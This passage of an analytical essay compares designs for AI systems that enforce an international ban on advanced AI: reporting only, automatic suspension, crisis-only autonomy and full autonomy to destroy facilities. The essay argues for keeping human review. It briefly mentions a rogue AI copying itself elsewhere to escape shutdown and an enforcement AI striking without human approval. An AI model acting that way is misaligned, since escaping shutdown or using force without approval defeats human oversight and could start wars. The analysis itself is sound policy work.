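It might be hard to keep the system so limited. To find well-hidden projects, it would need access to a lot of surveillance data. To outwit a violator using advanced AI, it might need to be nearly as capable as the systems the ban prohibits.

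Astral Codex Ten describes a more hopeful possibility. In Plan A, people give AI systems final control over nuclear weapons once they are very certain that the systems share human goals, perhaps around 2040. If someone attempted a coup and ordered a launch for no reason, the AI would refuse. This safeguard would be valuable if it worked, but it depends on solving the problem that a ban is meant to provide time for. It does not support letting a less trustworthy AI system use force while the ban is still needed.

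### The argument for full autonomy

The strongest argument for full autonomy depends on two assumptions: humanity could not recover from a missed AGI project, and such a project could develop faster than officials can deliberate. If both are true, human review would do more harm than good, because each hour of it helps the violator, while a company can recover from a wrongful shutdown.

The formula for the value of review shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that a missed project is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown, that a reviewer rejects 90 per cent of false alarms, and that waiting for the review loses the whole benefit of acting. Review would then be worthwhile only if fewer than about one alarm in 1,100 was real. A violator also couldn't bribe a machine as it might bribe an official, or count on it to hesitate. Astral Codex Ten doubts that even a nimble and competent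 government could respond well to an intelligence explosion that took only a year or two.

But wrongful force can also do irreversible harm. If a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war as bad as a missed project, then by the same formula, review would be better unless more than about 47 per cent of alarms were real. That holds even if the delay for review lost the whole benefit of acting on a real alarm.

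Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, but that evidence comes from conflicts in which people decided whether to fight. It is a weak guide to what would happen if a machine struck first by mistake, especially if the other side had also automated its response.

The argument for autonomy also requires the alarm to come too late for officials to decide but early enough for a machine to succeed. In Gan's example, officials would still have ten days when *F* reached 0.9. If the monitor noticed the project only in its last hour, the AI system might already have copied itself elsewhere, so cutting the power might achieve nothing.

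Those days would be useful. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first frantic days, and American officials later discarded them.

Governments can also lengthen the interval before any alarm occurs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments had decommissioned existing AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Decommissioning the chips would also mean losing the useful AI that runs on them, so their draft proposes the riskier option of keeping the chips and monitoring them.

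Plan A would allow much more computing power to accumulate. A list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that this adds "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect the extra chips to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Limiting the number of chips under the plan would reduce this danger.

In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has paused. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project that starts two years later needs only 5.74 months. Deterring cheating therefore requires more monitoring over time, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring would extend this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the price would make the agreement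 unworkable from the start.

The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country wants, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring and slower growth in computing power could give officials more time without giving a machine the power to attack.

Better algorithms could still shorten the time enforcers have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of normal progress. Another invention like that could come with little warning.

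There is therefore a good case for letting an AI system impose quick, reversible suspensions at registered sites without human approval, because a mistake there does limited harm and acting a few minutes sooner could stop an operator from copying a model. The case for letting it destroy a facility in a nuclear-armed state without that approval is weak.

### Four designs facing the same alarm

Suppose a monitor reports that 20,000 chips at a registered data centre in a nuclear-armed country began a forbidden training run ten hours ago. At the speed per chip used above, the run will pass the limit in about 25 hours. If the alarm is false, the chips are running a licensed climate model that a software update has mislabelled. An official needs two hours to find out whether the alarm is real.

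A report-only system would only send the evidence to the official. A suspension system would also pause the run and block outgoing data for up to 24 hours while the official decided. A crisis-only system would normally just report, but could disable the chips permanently without approval once governments had declared a crisis. A fully autonomous system could do so at any time.

| Design | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is true | If contact with the official is lost |
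|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | The climate model keeps running | The run continues for two hours, then the official has about 23 hours to stop it | The run continues unless a backup official gets the report |
| Automatic suspension, then a human decision | The climate model stops for two hours | The run stops at once, and the official decides what to do next | The pause lasts until a backup official answers or its time limit expires |
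| Autonomy only in a declared crisis | Like report only in normal times; in a crisis, the system destroys lawful equipment | Like report only in normal times; in a crisis, the run stops at once | In a crisis, the system acts alone and nobody can withdraw its authority |
| Full autonomy | The system destroys lawful equipment | The run stops at once | The system acts as usual, and nobody can correct it |

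A false alarm would do far more harm if it led to destroying chips than if it led to suspending their use. Suspending 20,000 H100s for two hours would waste about $80,000 of computing if renting a chip costs $2 an hour. Destroying them would cost $625 million at the MIRI draft's price, and the country's government might treat the destruction as an attack.

When the alarm is true, the three slower responses lose little. Suspension stops the run as quickly as full autonomy does. The report-only system, and the crisis-only system in normal times, would still leave the official most of a day to act. The operator could copy the model during the two-hour review, but if the building's outgoing connection carried 10 megabytes per second, only 7 per cent of a one-terabyte model could leave over it. Suspension would prevent even that, which is its main advantage.

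Lost contact is the hardest case. Perimeter's designers treated silence from Moscow as a possible sign of attack, but silence between a data centre and an official would usually mean a broken cable. If a paused run resumed automatically after 24 hours, a violator would only have to block the line for a day. If the pause never expired, a storm could shut down an innocent company for weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the pause to three days when nobody answers and send inspectors. They can usually reach a registered data centre, whereas nobody could have visited an American missile field to check Petrov's alarm.

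Crisis-only autonomy, the option closest to Perimeter, fits a ban badly. A well-hidden project would give governments no reason to declare a crisis, so the system would probably lack authority to act when it was most needed. In a declared crisis, the target's government would also be quicker to see a shutdown as the start of a war. It would be safer if declaring a crisis let the system suspend a run for longer, without giving it any new power to destroy.

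Full autonomy would have a clear advantage only if a violator could cut off every official and finish the project before inspectors arrived. In this example, automatic suspension would deal with that danger too.

The best arrangement for registered sites is probably automatic suspension followed by a human decision. If an alarm concerned a secret data centre instead, there would be no switch to suspend the run, and the only choices would be to report it or attack. An official could show the evidence to the other government and demand an inspection, and under most published estimates there would be weeks or longer to do so. A fully autonomous system would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed country based on indirect evidence that someone might have planted.
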